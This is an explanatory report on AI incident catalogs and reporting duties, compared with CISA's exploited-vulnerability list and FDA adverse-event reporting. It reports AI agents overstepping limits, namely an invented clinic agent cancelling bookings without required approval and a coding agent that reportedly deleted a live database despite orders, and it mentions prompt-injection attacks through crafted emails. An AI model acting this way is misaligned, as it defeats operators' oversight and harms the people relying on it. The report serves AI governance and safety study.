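# Catalogs of Observed AI Failures as a Tool for Governing Frontier AI

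## What is a catalog of observed AI failures for?

A catalog of observed AI failures records cases in which AI systems did harm, or nearly did, in real use. The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which files public reports under numbered events. The OECD gathers news stories in its AI Incidents Monitor. A newer catalog, the Agent Incident Registry, covers AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own with tools such as a web browser or a company's database.

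The people who keep these catalogs hope that developers will learn from one another's mistakes, but listing a failure doesn't oblige anyone to fix it. This limitation matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, because many companies can build products on the same model, and a failure in that model can then appear in all of them.

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

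In an invented example, a chain of clinics has an AI agent manage its appointment book, with a rule that the agent must not cancel a booking until a member of staff approves. When the calendar fills up, the agent tends to treat follow-up appointments as expendable. That tendency is a flaw from the first day, before anything has happened. One evening the agent prepares forty cancellations, and a nurse stops it just before it sends them without approval. That is a near miss. A week later nobody notices and the cancellations go out, but the clinic restores every booking by morning and no patient misses a treatment. This is a control incident despite the lack of harm, because the agent broke a limit that its operator set. The next month it happens again, and a patient misses a treatment and falls seriously ill. That is an AI incident by anyone's definition, and also a control incident.

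Finally, suppose a stranger finds that a line hidden in an email makes the agent cancel other people's appointments. This is a vulnerability. If the stranger uses it and a patient falls ill as a result, that is an AI incident but not a control incident, because the agent was following someone's instructions, even though that person wasn't authorized to give them.

"Flaw" is the broadest of these terms. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a design for a common reporting form, defines it as any conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone intended harm and whether or not harm has occurred. Security professionals use "vulnerability" where safety engineers use "hazard", and the paper defines both as conditions that may lead to an incident.

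"Control incident" is a much newer term. Three US agencies, the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA, defined it in October 2026 in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*. Under their definition, a control incident occurs when one or more agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the policies, controls or security measures an operator uses to set the scope of a task or maintain human oversight. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. The action need not affect an outside party. (The agencies write "SI", for super intelligence, where most people write AI.)

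The agencies also distinguish control incidents, which an AI system causes, from cybersecurity incidents, which target a system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another firm's network unasked. An agent that makes an unauthorised payment, however, may cause only a control incident. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security reporting for agents, draws a similar line between safety, which protects outsiders from the AI system, and security, which protects the AI system from malicious outsiders. This distinction affects reporting because a security report needs information about the attacker, and many safety failures have no attacker. Still, the word "incident" often covers both. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a bulletin on a meeting of more than 400 participants, puts attacks on AI systems under the same heading as harms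 from misuse, malfunction and unintended actions.

The main definitions of an AI incident differ on whether near misses, such as the nurse's catch, count. The OECD's definition, set out in *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead, directly or indirectly, to actual harm to health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. The OECD classes near misses as "AI hazards", its term for events that could plausibly lead to such harm. The AI Incident Database includes both harms and near harms, even if they are only alleged. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compared these and other definitions and found that policy documents mostly require realised harm. The EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" does,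 while California's SB 53, a law on frontier developers, also covers one kind of deception by a model before anyone has been harmed.

In the clinic, the flaw is the same throughout, and only the nurse's attention separates the near miss from the events that followed. If a definition requires harm, what gets recorded therefore depends partly on luck. But "could plausibly lead to harm" has no clear boundary, and Sidhu and colleagues point out that a wider duty to report puts a heavier burden on those who report and on the authorities that must read the reports. A vague boundary is acceptable in a collection kept for learning, but it is a less suitable basis for a legal duty with a deadline.

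*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates harm that occurred from harm that was only shown to be possible. In June 2025, researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data. In July, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to change anything. The registry codes the deletion as realised harm and the Copilot exploit as demonstrated capability, since no source documents harm to a customer. Many people would call both events "incidents", but a reader who counts them together learns little from the total.

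### From aviation to the AI Incident Database

The idea of learning from a shared file of failures came to AI from aviation, but the word "incident" changed meaning. In aviation, an "accident" involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an "incident" is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. A small cockpit fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them. An aviation incident is therefore closer to what AI researchers call a near miss.

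In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) partly attributes an 81-fold fall in air travel deaths per passenger mile since 1970 to archiving and analysing both accidents and less serious incidents. It is hard to tell how much this contributed, because aircraft and training improved over the same decades.

Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, at first with help from the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed by them and civil society groups. Until then, a few individuals had kept lists of AI failures in online documents, and anyone looking for failures relevant to a particular product had to go through them link by link. Besides aviation, McGregor modeled the database on the CVE system, which gives each publicly known software vulnerability a number so that everyone can refer to it the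 same way. By 2020, the CVE system held 141,076 entries, and the new database had indexed more than 1,000 reports.

The founding paper describes the catalog's intended readers. A product manager planning a recommender for children would find that YouTube Kids had recommended inappropriate content. A risk officer about to launch automatic translation would find that a social network had once translated "good morning" as "attack them", and that the police had arrested the user who posted it. McGregor argued that once people have listed and shared the bad outcomes, a company can no longer go ahead without knowing about them. But the catalog works by persuasion, and nothing in its design stops a company from going ahead anyway.

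The database has since become a standard reference, and the OECD drew on it for its own reporting framework. McGregor (2026) recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that the plan also called for companies and governments to collect and share their own incident data, and concedes that this has not happened as hoped.

### Why tests before release are not enough

Developers already test their models before release. In an evaluation they set the model tasks and score the results, and in red-teaming they attack it to find weaknesses. They control the conditions and can run the same trial a thousand times to measure a failure rate, ideally without anyone getting hurt. These are large advantages over waiting for failures to happen, but testers have to think of a failure before they can test for it.

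In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) judge the methods for foreseeing misuse to be immature, particularly for frontier systems, whose capabilities depend on the context, the prompt, the attached tools and other downstream software. They add that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Longpre and colleagues write that developers cannot find every critical flaw by themselves, especially in settings that nobody considered during development.

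Kumar and colleagues show the gap by comparing their registry of 487 records with InjecAgent, a test suite of 1,054 cases in which an attacker plants text to redirect an agent. The suite covers three of the registry's twelve "attack surfaces", the parts of a system through which problems can enter, and an attacker triggers every case. The registry includes 92 failures with no attacker, and 87 of those did real harm.

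InjecAgent was designed to test how agents respond to planted instructions, and it does. But a developer whose agent passes all 1,054 cases has learned nothing about whether it will delete a customer's database during ordinary work. This doesn't show that tests in general can't catch such failures, and now that the Replit deletion is on record, anyone can write a test for it. A good part of the value of observed failures is that testers can learn from them what they hadn't thought to test.

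A catalog can establish that a failure happens in use, and often how it came about, but not how frequently it happens. Of the registry's 487 records, 38% involved realised harm, but that share depends mostly on where the compilers found their material. Only five of the 285 records from research demonstrations or responsible disclosure by researchers involved realised harm, compared with 179 of the 202 records of attacks in the wild and failures without an attacker. The 38% is not an estimate of how dangerous agents are, because a rate needs a denominator, usually called exposure, and nobody has counted the occasions on which agents worked as they should.

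### A database, a duty to report and a binding list

At least three instruments with different purposes are called "incident reporting" or something similar, though people often speak of them as one. An incident database keeps records so that others can learn from them, and has no legal effect of its own. A duty to report requires someone, usually a company, to tell an authority that a certain kind of event has occurred. With a binding list, each entry by itself creates a legal duty to act by a deadline.

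Each can exist without the others. The AI Incident Database has run for years on voluntary contributions, and its entries don't oblige anyone to act. The EU AI Act and SB 53 require reports of the most serious events, yet McGregor observes that the infrastructure to collect, analyse and distribute such data at scale does not exist. A binding list can also work without a reporting duty. The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog obliges federal civilian agencies to deal with listed software flaws by a set date. Listing a flaw requires reliable evidence that attackers have used it, but anyone can supply that evidence.

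The most serious mistake is to treat reporting a failure as fixing it. The OECD's reporting framework, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), has 29 criteria but expressly gives no guidance on preventive or corrective action after an incident. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of slides from the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier developers' industry body, separates reporting, in which a company notifies an authority after the event, from response, in which people contain the damage and recover from it. The Forum warns against assuming that requiring companies to report can replace the capacity to respond. Its members would bear the cost of any mandate, so they have an interest in saying this, but the distinction is sound. It also applies to databases, since, as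 Sidhu and colleagues put it, collecting information about incidents does not in itself produce learning or reduce risk.

### From detection to a checked repair

For a binding list to prevent harm, six things have to happen in order. Someone must detect the failure and report it to whoever keeps the list. The keeper must confirm that an AI system failed, identify which one, and then list the failure. Whoever has the duty to fix it must do so, and someone must then check that the fix works.

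Detecting many incidents already depends on people. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A person who notices a problem must find the right place to report it and be willing to do so. Only three of the twelve reporting systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed accept anonymous reports.

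The number of incidents may be very large. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models (ABC News, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior and vows to track it*, 2026). It was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally (Fried and Sabin, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, 2026). Ten days later, Mills (*Scoop*, 2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. The two figures may well be counts of different things. Still, nobody could set a deadline for each of tens of thousands of events, so a catalog's keeper would have to choose among them.

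Confirming a failure takes more evidence than the catalogs now require. Kumar and colleagues admit a record only if a source and a verbatim quotation support it, and they note that this is not the same as independently reproducing the failure. That standard is reasonable for a research collection, but a company facing an expensive repair would contest it.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through to enter a public database, from being detected to fitting the database's scope, with biases that compound from one filter to the next. Losses would also compound across the six steps of a binding list. If each step succeeded four times in five, independently of the others, only about 26 of every 100 failures would end in a repair that someone had checked.

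The funnel ends when a failure is recorded. Fixing and checking come afterwards, and the AI field has the least to build on for these steps. A fix can mean retraining a model, filtering its outputs, reducing an agent's permissions or withdrawing the product, and these options differ greatly in cost and in how much of the problem they fix. In voluntary guidance, NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to verify and strengthen containment before letting an agent resume work after a control incident.

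## How does the US list of exploited software flaws force repairs?

Companies and researchers publish software vulnerabilities faster than anyone can repair them. The National Vulnerability Database, a US government register, held more than 160,000 when CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote the guidance for *BOD 22-01*, the order that created the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog. Attackers had publicly exploited fewer than 4% of all known vulnerabilities. Security teams often decide what to repair first by a severity score, which rates how much damage a flaw could do and how easily, but not whether anyone is exploiting it. CISA considered this a poor guide because many flaws rated "critical" have been exploited only in a laboratory, while some of the most damaging attacks combined several flaws with medium or low scores.

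CISA decided that flaws attackers had already used should be repaired before flaws that only looked dangerous. On November 3, 2021, CISA (2021) announced Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which created the catalog and required civilian agencies to repair every flaw CISA added to it.

### Who has to obey

A binding operational directive is a compulsory order to the civilian agencies of the executive branch. Federal law lets the Secretary of Homeland Security develop these orders and requires agencies to comply. The law exempts national security systems and some systems of the military and the intelligence agencies. Within those limits, the 2021 order covered all software and hardware on federal information systems, including those that a company hosts for an agency.

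The order requires agencies that use the faulty software to install a fix or stop using the product. It does not bind the vendor, which may still publish a fix because its customers expect one. Nor does it bind private firms, states or cities, though CISA urges all of them to follow the list.

Under BOD 22-01, an agency had two weeks to repair a listed flaw, or six months if the flaw's identifier dated from before 2021. CISA could change these default deadlines if the risk to the government was grave. Agencies also had to report their progress, preferably through an automatic feed to a federal dashboard. CISA granted no waivers but invited agencies with special difficulties to contact it. An agency that couldn't install an update in time had to remove the product from its network, and CISA counted isolating the product as removal.

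### How a flaw gets on the list

CISA lists a flaw when it has an identifier, there is reliable evidence that someone has exploited it, and there is a clear way to fix it.

The identifier is a number from the CVE system, which McGregor used as a model for the AI Incident Database. Software companies, open-source projects and research groups can sign up to assign these numbers. An agency's software can use the numbers to match the list against the flaws found on the agency's machines.

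CISA can meet the evidence condition without identifying a victim or estimating the damage. Its *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines exploitation as the execution of malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. An attempt counts even if it fails because the target wasn't vulnerable, and so does an attack on a honeypot, a decoy machine that defenders set up to attract intruders. Scanning the internet for vulnerable machines does not count, nor does a researcher's demonstration. CISA therefore only has to determine whether someone has really tried to exploit the flaw, which must be a large part of why it can keep the list current.

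*Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that honeypots run by the security firm Wiz caught attackers using a flaw in LiteLLM, a program through which organisations send requests to many companies' AI models. It also reports that CISA has put the flaw in the catalog. Wiz does not claim that its sighting led to the listing, but a sighting of that kind would be enough under CISA's rules.

CISA handles reports differently depending on their source. It accepts a vendor's announcement that attackers are exploiting the vendor's product. When a security researcher or a partner government brings a report, CISA meets with them to discuss the evidence. If the report comes from a news story, an academic paper or another company's press release, CISA's analysts check the wording and go back to the original source. When they aren't fully convinced, they keep an internal note and wait for more evidence. CISA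 says it updates the catalog within 24 hours of having evidence of exploitation.

The last condition, a clear fix, usually means an update from the vendor. If the vendor no longer supports the product, the fix is to remove it, so old flaws in abandoned software can still go on the list. CISA takes an entry off only if the vendor's update causes worse problems than the flaw, and restores it once the vendor has fixed those problems. The condition is fair to agencies because they never face a deadline for a repair that nobody knows how to make. It also excludes exploited flaws with no known remedy, which are arguably the most alarming kind.

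### Four questions that set the deadline

On June 10, 2026, CISA replaced the 2021 order with *BOD 26-04* (2026), which keeps the catalog but drops the fixed deadlines. CISA said it made the change because attackers' use of AI may shorten the time between a patch's release and exploitation of the flaw it fixes, and because agencies should concentrate on the most dangerous flaws instead of treating all flaws alike.

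The deadline now depends on four questions:

- Can untrusted outsiders reach the affected system over a public network?
- Is the flaw in the KEV catalog?
- Can an attacker automate every step needed to exploit it?
- Does the attacker gain total control of the system, or only partial control?

CISA publishes its answers to the last three questions for every numbered flaw. Only the agency can answer the first, because the answer depends on how the agency has set up its own machines. CERT/CC's *How to Use the CISA Response Timeline SSVC Decision Tree* lists all sixteen combinations of the four answers, and the table below condenses them.

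| Outsiders can reach the system | Attack can be automated | Control gained | Deadline if not in the catalog | Deadline if in the catalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Partial | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | No | Total | Next major upgrade | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| Yes | No | Partial | 60 days | 14 days |
| No | Yes | Total | 60 days | 3 days, with forensic check |
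| Yes | No | Total | 14 days | 3 days, with forensic check |
| Yes | Yes | Partial | 14 days | 3 days |
| Yes | Yes | Total | 3 days | 3 days, with forensic check |

Listing a flaw shortens its repair deadline in seven of the eight rows. In the eighth, where the deadline is already three days, listing adds the forensic check. Every listed flaw must be fixed within two weeks. Generally, a flaw that meets three or more of the four criteria must be fixed within three days.

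The last row also shows how far the new order departs from BOD 22-01, which set deadlines only for listed flaws. Now a flaw has a three-day deadline if outsiders can reach it, exploit it automatically and gain total control through it, even if no attacker has ever exploited it. CISA now considers predicted harm as well as recorded harm, and in this one case the prediction is enough for the shortest deadline.

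The forensic check is needed because a patch does not remove an intruder who got in before it was installed. Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* summarises CISA's guidance for the check. Within two hours of a listing, an agency should work out whether it needs the check and call in a response team. Within a day, it should save the contents of the machine's memory, which a restart would erase, and only then install the patch. By the end of the third day, it should report whether anyone broke in.

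Deadlines also change with circumstances. According to *CISA BOD 26-04* (2026), a guide from Tenable, which sells tools for finding vulnerabilities, an agency gets more time if it takes a machine off the public internet, and less as soon as CISA adds the flaw to the catalog. Allowing more time for a disconnected machine is sensible because the risk is lower, but it means an agency must always know which of its machines outsiders can reach. Agencies must start meeting the new deadlines by December 7, 2026, so it's too early for evidence of how well they do.

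### One entry from listing to due date

Networks Asia's *Weekly Security Brief* (2026) lists four flaws that CISA added to the catalog on November 18, 2026, with their deadlines. One of them, CVE-2026-40217, is in LiteLLM but is not the flaw that Wiz's honeypots caught. It is an "unprotected alternate channel", which means that the program protects its main access route but leaves another without the same protection. It had to be fixed by December 2, fourteen days after the listing. Two others, in the web-service software Apache Axis and in REDCap, which researchers use to collect study data, had to be fixed by November 21.

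In the table, a listed flaw has a fourteen-day repair deadline if it meets at most one of the other three criteria, and a three-day deadline if it meets at least two.

An agency first had to find out whether it had LiteLLM. That can be hard, because companies build open-source programs like this into their own products. In such cases, CISA advises getting the patch from the company that sold the product. If a commercial provider ran the software for the agency, the provider had to report to the agency, which then reported to CISA. After that, the agency had to install the update or take LiteLLM off its network.

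CISA's finding on November 18 applied to every agency, so nobody had to show that LiteLLM had harmed this particular one or that anyone was likely to attack it. The catalog can force repairs at scale because a single finding creates the same duty in more than a hundred agencies, and none of them can dispute the finding. The catalog doesn't record whether they all met the deadline.

### Do the repairs happen?

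On December 6, 2026, the catalog held 1,814 entries with a due date, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV remediation deadlines*, a tracker on a security news site. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a count by an IT firm, found 324 additions between January 1 and November 27, up from 224 in the same period of 2025. Most of the increase came after July. It may reflect more attacks or more diligent listing by CISA, but the agencies have more work either way.

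The best-known figures on repairs come from Verizon, a telecommunications company that also sells security services. CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that two CISA officials cited them in support of the new directive. In 2025, organisations fully repaired only 26% of the catalog's vulnerabilities, down from 38% the year before. The median time to a full repair rose to 43 days, about three times the two weeks that BOD 22-01 allowed for most flaws.

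These results are poor, but they are weak evidence about whether a legal duty works, because Verizon's figures describe organisations in general, most of which presumably had no duty to follow the list. The figures do show that publishing a list of flaws under active attack, with a known fix for each, doesn't by itself get most of them repaired. The measure is also strict. An organisation that has patched 99 of its 100 machines has presumably not "fully" repaired the flaw, though it has removed most of the risk.

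Comparing repair times for listed and unlisted flaws would come closer to answering the question, but it could mislead. CISA lists only flaws that have a fix and that attackers are known to use, and a careful owner would repair those first anyway. If listed flaws are repaired sooner, the list may have caused this, or CISA may have listed flaws that would have been repaired sooner regardless. A better design would track the same flaw inside and outside the agencies, before and after its listing. If repairs speed up on the day of listing, and more so where the order applies, the duty to repair is probably the reason.

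Such a study would still be hard to make complete, because a security company that scans the internet can find only the machines that face it. CISA's scanning service has the same limit, so for systems deeper inside a network CISA depends on what the agencies' own tools report. Under BOD 22-01, CISA reported the agencies' progress each year to the Secretary of Homeland Security, the White House budget office and the National Cyber Director. People inside the government are therefore best placed to know whether the duty works.

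CISA tested the new deadlines on one large agency's data before issuing the order. Only 1% of the agency's vulnerabilities fell into the three-day group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. CISA argues that agencies can drop a lot of low-value work and spend the time on the few urgent repairs. Tod Beardsley, who used to run the KEV section at CISA, expects three-day deadlines to be frequent and wrote on LinkedIn that he was "dubious" that more than a hundred agencies could meet them.

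CISA's 1% is a share of all the vulnerabilities on an agency's machines, most of which are not in the catalog, so it is compatible with Beardsley's "frequent." Among new catalog entries, short deadlines are common. Of the seven deadlines still to come in the December 6 count, three allowed three days and four allowed fourteen. The catalog now gains about one entry a day, so an agency with a lot of different software should expect urgent work most weeks. We can't tell from one agency's data whether the staff will keep up.

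### Where the list falls short

Repair deadlines start only after someone has tried to exploit a flaw. CISA can list the flaw within a day of seeing the evidence, but the list cannot protect the first victims. By CISA's figures, attackers start using 42% of the flaws they exploit on the day of disclosure, half within two days, and three quarters within 28 days. An agency could meet every two-week deadline and still be open to attack for most of the period when a flaw is most in use. The three-day deadlines shorten this exposure but do not eliminate it.

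The list also misses some flaws that attackers are using, because they have no CVE number, they have no fix, or the evidence has not yet convinced CISA. An alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), notes that the new guidance doesn't address flaws that attackers exploit before CISA has listed them, or flaws without a patch. The four questions do help with unlisted flaws, which can now carry a deadline as short as three days, but not with unpatched ones. CISA warns organisations not to use the catalog as their only guide. Its strict evidence rule makes each entry hard to dispute, but it also means that a flaw's absence from the list doesn't show that attackers aren't using it.

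BOD 22-01 required agencies to report which listed flaws they had repaired, but it did not penalise those that missed the deadlines, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. "Binding" in the order's name means that the law requires agencies to obey, not that CISA can fine them. The pressure comes from inside the government, where an agency's failures appear on a dashboard and in a report to the people who oversee its budget. This pressure is real, but it depends on whether those people care about the failures.

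### How the duty spread to companies

Agencies buy much of their computing from private companies, so an order to agencies soon affects their suppliers. BOD 26-04 doesn't bind a contractor directly unless the contract says so, but it directs agencies to review their contracts and identify the changes needed to comply. The law firm Wiley Rein expects contracting officers to start writing the requirements into contracts. The firm calls the deadlines "aggressive, bordering on unrealistic" and worries that people will mistake them for a patching schedule that every organisation should follow. Wiley Rein advises contractors who would have to meet the deadlines, so its view is partly an advocate's, but the former head of the KEV section has a similar doubt about the three-day limit.

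Cloud companies face firmer enforcement. FedRAMP (2022), the federal programme that certifies cloud services for government use, issued guidance on the first directive within a few months. Its response to the second has been much tougher. FedRAMP (2026) had planned to make its new rules on handling vulnerabilities mandatory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. Six days after CISA issued BOD 26-04, it moved the start to December 7, 2026, and the end of the grace period to March 7, 2027. During the grace period, a service that isn't following the rules can keep its certification only under a corrective plan, and every agency will be notified of the plan. A service that still isn't following the rules after the grace period will lose its certification.

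Under the rules, cloud companies must repair listed flaws by CISA's deadlines unless they have valid technical reasons not to. For other flaws, they can sometimes make an attack impossible to automate, or cut off access from the internet, instead of fully repairing the flaw. But they must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence otherwise. CISA does not require agencies to make this assumption.

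So the heaviest penalty falls on companies that the directive doesn't bind. A cloud provider that ignores the rules can lose its federal customers, while an agency that missed a deadline under BOD 22-01 risked little more than embarrassment. The government didn't need a new law regulating cloud companies, because it could set conditions as a customer, but a company with no federal customers can ignore those conditions.

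Beyond that, the list spreads by example. Tenable calls the catalog the industry's most widely adopted signal for deciding what to repair first, and expects the four questions to catch on similarly. It gives no figures, and it sells products that help customers comply. Even if it is right that many organisations consult the catalog, Verizon's 26% suggests that they often don't finish the repairs.

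### AI software in the catalog

The catalog already covers some of the software that people use to run AI. In August 2026, CISA listed a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. An attacker could use the flaw to run code without logging in (ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds Actively Exploited Langflow, N-central, and Apache Tomcat Vulnerabilities to KEV* (2026)). In early September, CISA added a batch of seven flaws, including some in LiteLLM; Kestra, which automates chains of computing tasks; and Starlette, a toolkit for building web services (eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026)). LiteLLM has had at least three entries, counting an earlier one described in ThaiCERT's *CISA Adds BerriAI LiteLLM and Check Point Security Gateway Vulnerabilities to KEV*.

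LiteLLM is an attractive target because it can hold an organisation's access keys for every model provider it uses, handles each prompt and answer, and can connect models to other tools. Wiz, a security vendor, found it in about a third of the cloud environments in its own data, which may not represent organisations in general. An agency that patches LiteLLM on time therefore protects something important to its use of AI.

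These are still ordinary software flaws. A programmer made a mistake in the code around a model, an attacker exploited it, and the maintainers could publish a fix that works the same way for everyone who installs it. The model itself could have behaved perfectly. The case of the coding agent that reportedly deleted a customer's database on Replit differs because no attacker ran malicious code and there was no CVE number for an agency to look up. Even if CISA listed every exploited flaw in LiteLLM and every agency repaired them by the deadline, no one would have to change how a model behaves.

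## How do reports of harm lead to mandatory action in medicine, aviation and road safety?

When CISA lists a software flaw, someone has already found the faulty code and worked out a remedy. Regulators of medicines, aircraft and cars usually start with only a report of harm, such as a patient's death or a car hitting a pedestrian, before anyone knows whether the product was at fault or how to make it safe. These reports can still lead to orders that companies must obey, though sometimes slowly.

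### Who must report harm from a medicine

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves most drugs on the evidence of trials with at most a few thousand people. A reaction that affects one patient in 50,000 will probably not appear until the drug is on sale. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues make the same point about frontier AI models in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, and argue for a reporting system like those in healthcare and transport.

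After approving a product, the FDA relies heavily on adverse event reports, which record harm that followed the product's use without requiring proof that the product caused it. The federal rule for drug makers, eCFR's *Postmarketing reporting of adverse drug experiences*, covers any adverse event associated with a drug's use, "whether or not considered drug related", including overdoses and cases in which the drug failed to work. The company must review adverse event information it receives from any source in any country, even an unpublished paper.

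The company has 15 calendar days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected, and must investigate it promptly. Serious events include deaths, hospital stays, lasting disabilities and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only something milder or less specific. For example, the death of liver tissue is unexpected if the label mentions only hepatitis. All other events go into periodic reports, which are quarterly for the first three years after approval and yearly after that. The label therefore serves as a list of known harms, and the 15-day reports mostly cover harms that aren't on it.

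Under the rule, a report is not an admission that the drug caused the harm, and the company may deny that it did. But if the company fails to report, the FDA can withdraw the drug's approval, which ends its sale. The report form has fields for the product's code and lot number, whether the reaction stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it came back when the patient resumed. If both happened, that is about the best evidence available from a single case that the drug caused the reaction.

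Manufacturers of medical devices must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions within 30 days of learning about them, according to BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*. These manufacturers supply more than 95% of the reports in the FDA's device database, according to RAPS, a society for people who work in regulatory affairs. Doctors and patients can also report problems with drugs and devices, but they generally don't have to.

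### How a statistical signal works

The FDA used to process about 6 million adverse event reports a year in seven databases. In March 2026 it began to merge them into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which publishes reports as they come in instead of every quarter. *Adverse Events Centralized* (law firm Morgan Lewis, 2026) notes that the launch didn't change what companies have to submit.

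Nobody can study 6 million reports one by one, so analysts look for combinations of a drug and an event that appear more often than they would expect. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR). It compares how large a share of one drug's reports mention the event with the same share for all other drugs:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

Here is an invented example for a new drug and liver failure.

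| | Reports of liver failure | Reports of other events |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | a = 30 | b = 970 |
| All other drugs | c = 5,000 | d = 995,000 |

Liver failure makes up 30 of the new drug's 1,000 reports (3%) and 5,000 of the 1,000,000 reports for all other drugs (0.5%). Its share is therefore 3 / 0.5 = 6 times as high for the new drug. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation.

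The formula doesn't use the number of people who took the drug, which the reports don't contain. Missing reports don't change the ratio if all kinds of events are equally underreported. If doctors report only one in twenty events of every kind, all four numbers shrink by the same factor and the ratio is still 6. But the ratio can mislead when some events are more likely to be reported than others. If a newspaper covers the liver cases, doctors might send in 30 more that they would not otherwise have reported. The drug then has 60 liver reports out of 1,030, and the ratio rises to nearly 12, although the drug is no more dangerous than before. If instead the drug also causes a harmless rash and 1,000 patients report it, liver failure falls to 30 of 2,000 reports and the ratio drops to 3.

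So a high ratio is a reason to investigate, not proof that the drug caused the harm. The new drug's patients may already have had liver problems, particularly if the drug treats hepatitis. The same case may also be in the data twice, so *A Comprehensive Disproportionality Analysis of Drug‐Related Head Injury Reports*, a study of FDA data, kept only the latest version of each case. The editorial *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* warns that such estimates reflect the reporting process as much as the drug. It recommends checking whether the signal also appears in other databases, such as those of Japan, the EU or the World Health Organization. That helps with local influences on reporting, such as a newspaper story, but not if the drug's patients have hepatitis in every country.

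Even when a signal is true, a patient can't use it to work out how large the risk is, because 30 cases among 10,000 users could produce the same ratio of 6 as 30 cases among 10 million.

### From a signal to an order

A 2007 law requires the FDA to screen its reports and publish a quarterly list of potential signals of serious risk. A drug's appearance on the list means that the FDA has started to evaluate the signal. FDA's *New Safety Information or Potential Signals of Serious Risks* explains that a listing doesn't mean the drug has the risk, and that the FDA isn't telling doctors to stop prescribing it. Unlike an entry in CISA's catalog, a listing doesn't require anyone outside the agency to act.

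After its review, the FDA may decide that no action is needed. Otherwise it can gather more data, require a new warning on the label, or require a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy, a set of safeguards that can, for example, limit a drug to specially certified pharmacies. In the worst cases the drug comes off the market. The FDA can order the recall of a dangerous device, but for most drugs it has to ask the company for a recall, backed by the threat of further action.

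The FDA can act before it is certain that a drug causes harm. For a label warning, the law requires "reasonable evidence of a causal association", and *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials* notes that how much evidence this means is open to interpretation. According to the same article, about two thirds of the FDA's major drug safety actions in 2009 relied on individual case reports. Such reports can therefore support compulsory measures when experts have examined them, despite their statistical weaknesses.

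The evaluation can take years. Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues traced 603 potential signals that the FDA identified between 2008 and 2019, in a study summarised by Physician's Weekly (2022). By December 2021 the FDA had resolved 68.5% of them, and 78% of those had led to regulatory action. About 190 signals were still open at least two years after the FDA identified them. The FDA's staff had already picked these signals out of a much larger number of unusual ratios, so the 78% does not measure how often an unusual ratio leads to action.

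For example, the FDA's list for April to June 2022 includes a possible drug interaction for everolimus and sirolimus, which doctors use to prevent transplant rejection. In February 2023, nearly eight months after the quarter ended, the FDA was still "evaluating the need for regulatory action".

### Missing and late reports

Most adverse drug reactions never reach a regulator. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a review that compared voluntary reports with the reactions found by monitoring patients in hospitals and general practices. The review estimated that as many as 94% of reactions went unreported. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* gives a similar, older estimate that 5–10% of reactions are reported, but treats the true extent of under-reporting as unknown.

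Doctors often don't report even the worst cases. In toxic epidermal necrolysis, large areas of a patient's skin die and peel off, and many patients die. Canada had 674 episodes in six years, and its monitoring programme received reports of only 4% of them. A single Australian centre, however, reported 71.6% of its severe skin reactions. The difference suggests that reporting depends heavily on local habits.

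Adverse events with medical devices also seem to be underreported. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of knowledge, attitude, and practice survey* pooled surveys of health workers and found that about 45% had encountered an adverse event with a device, while about 17% had ever reported one. The surveys varied widely and the two figures come from partly different sets of studies, so the gap is only a rough guide to underreporting.

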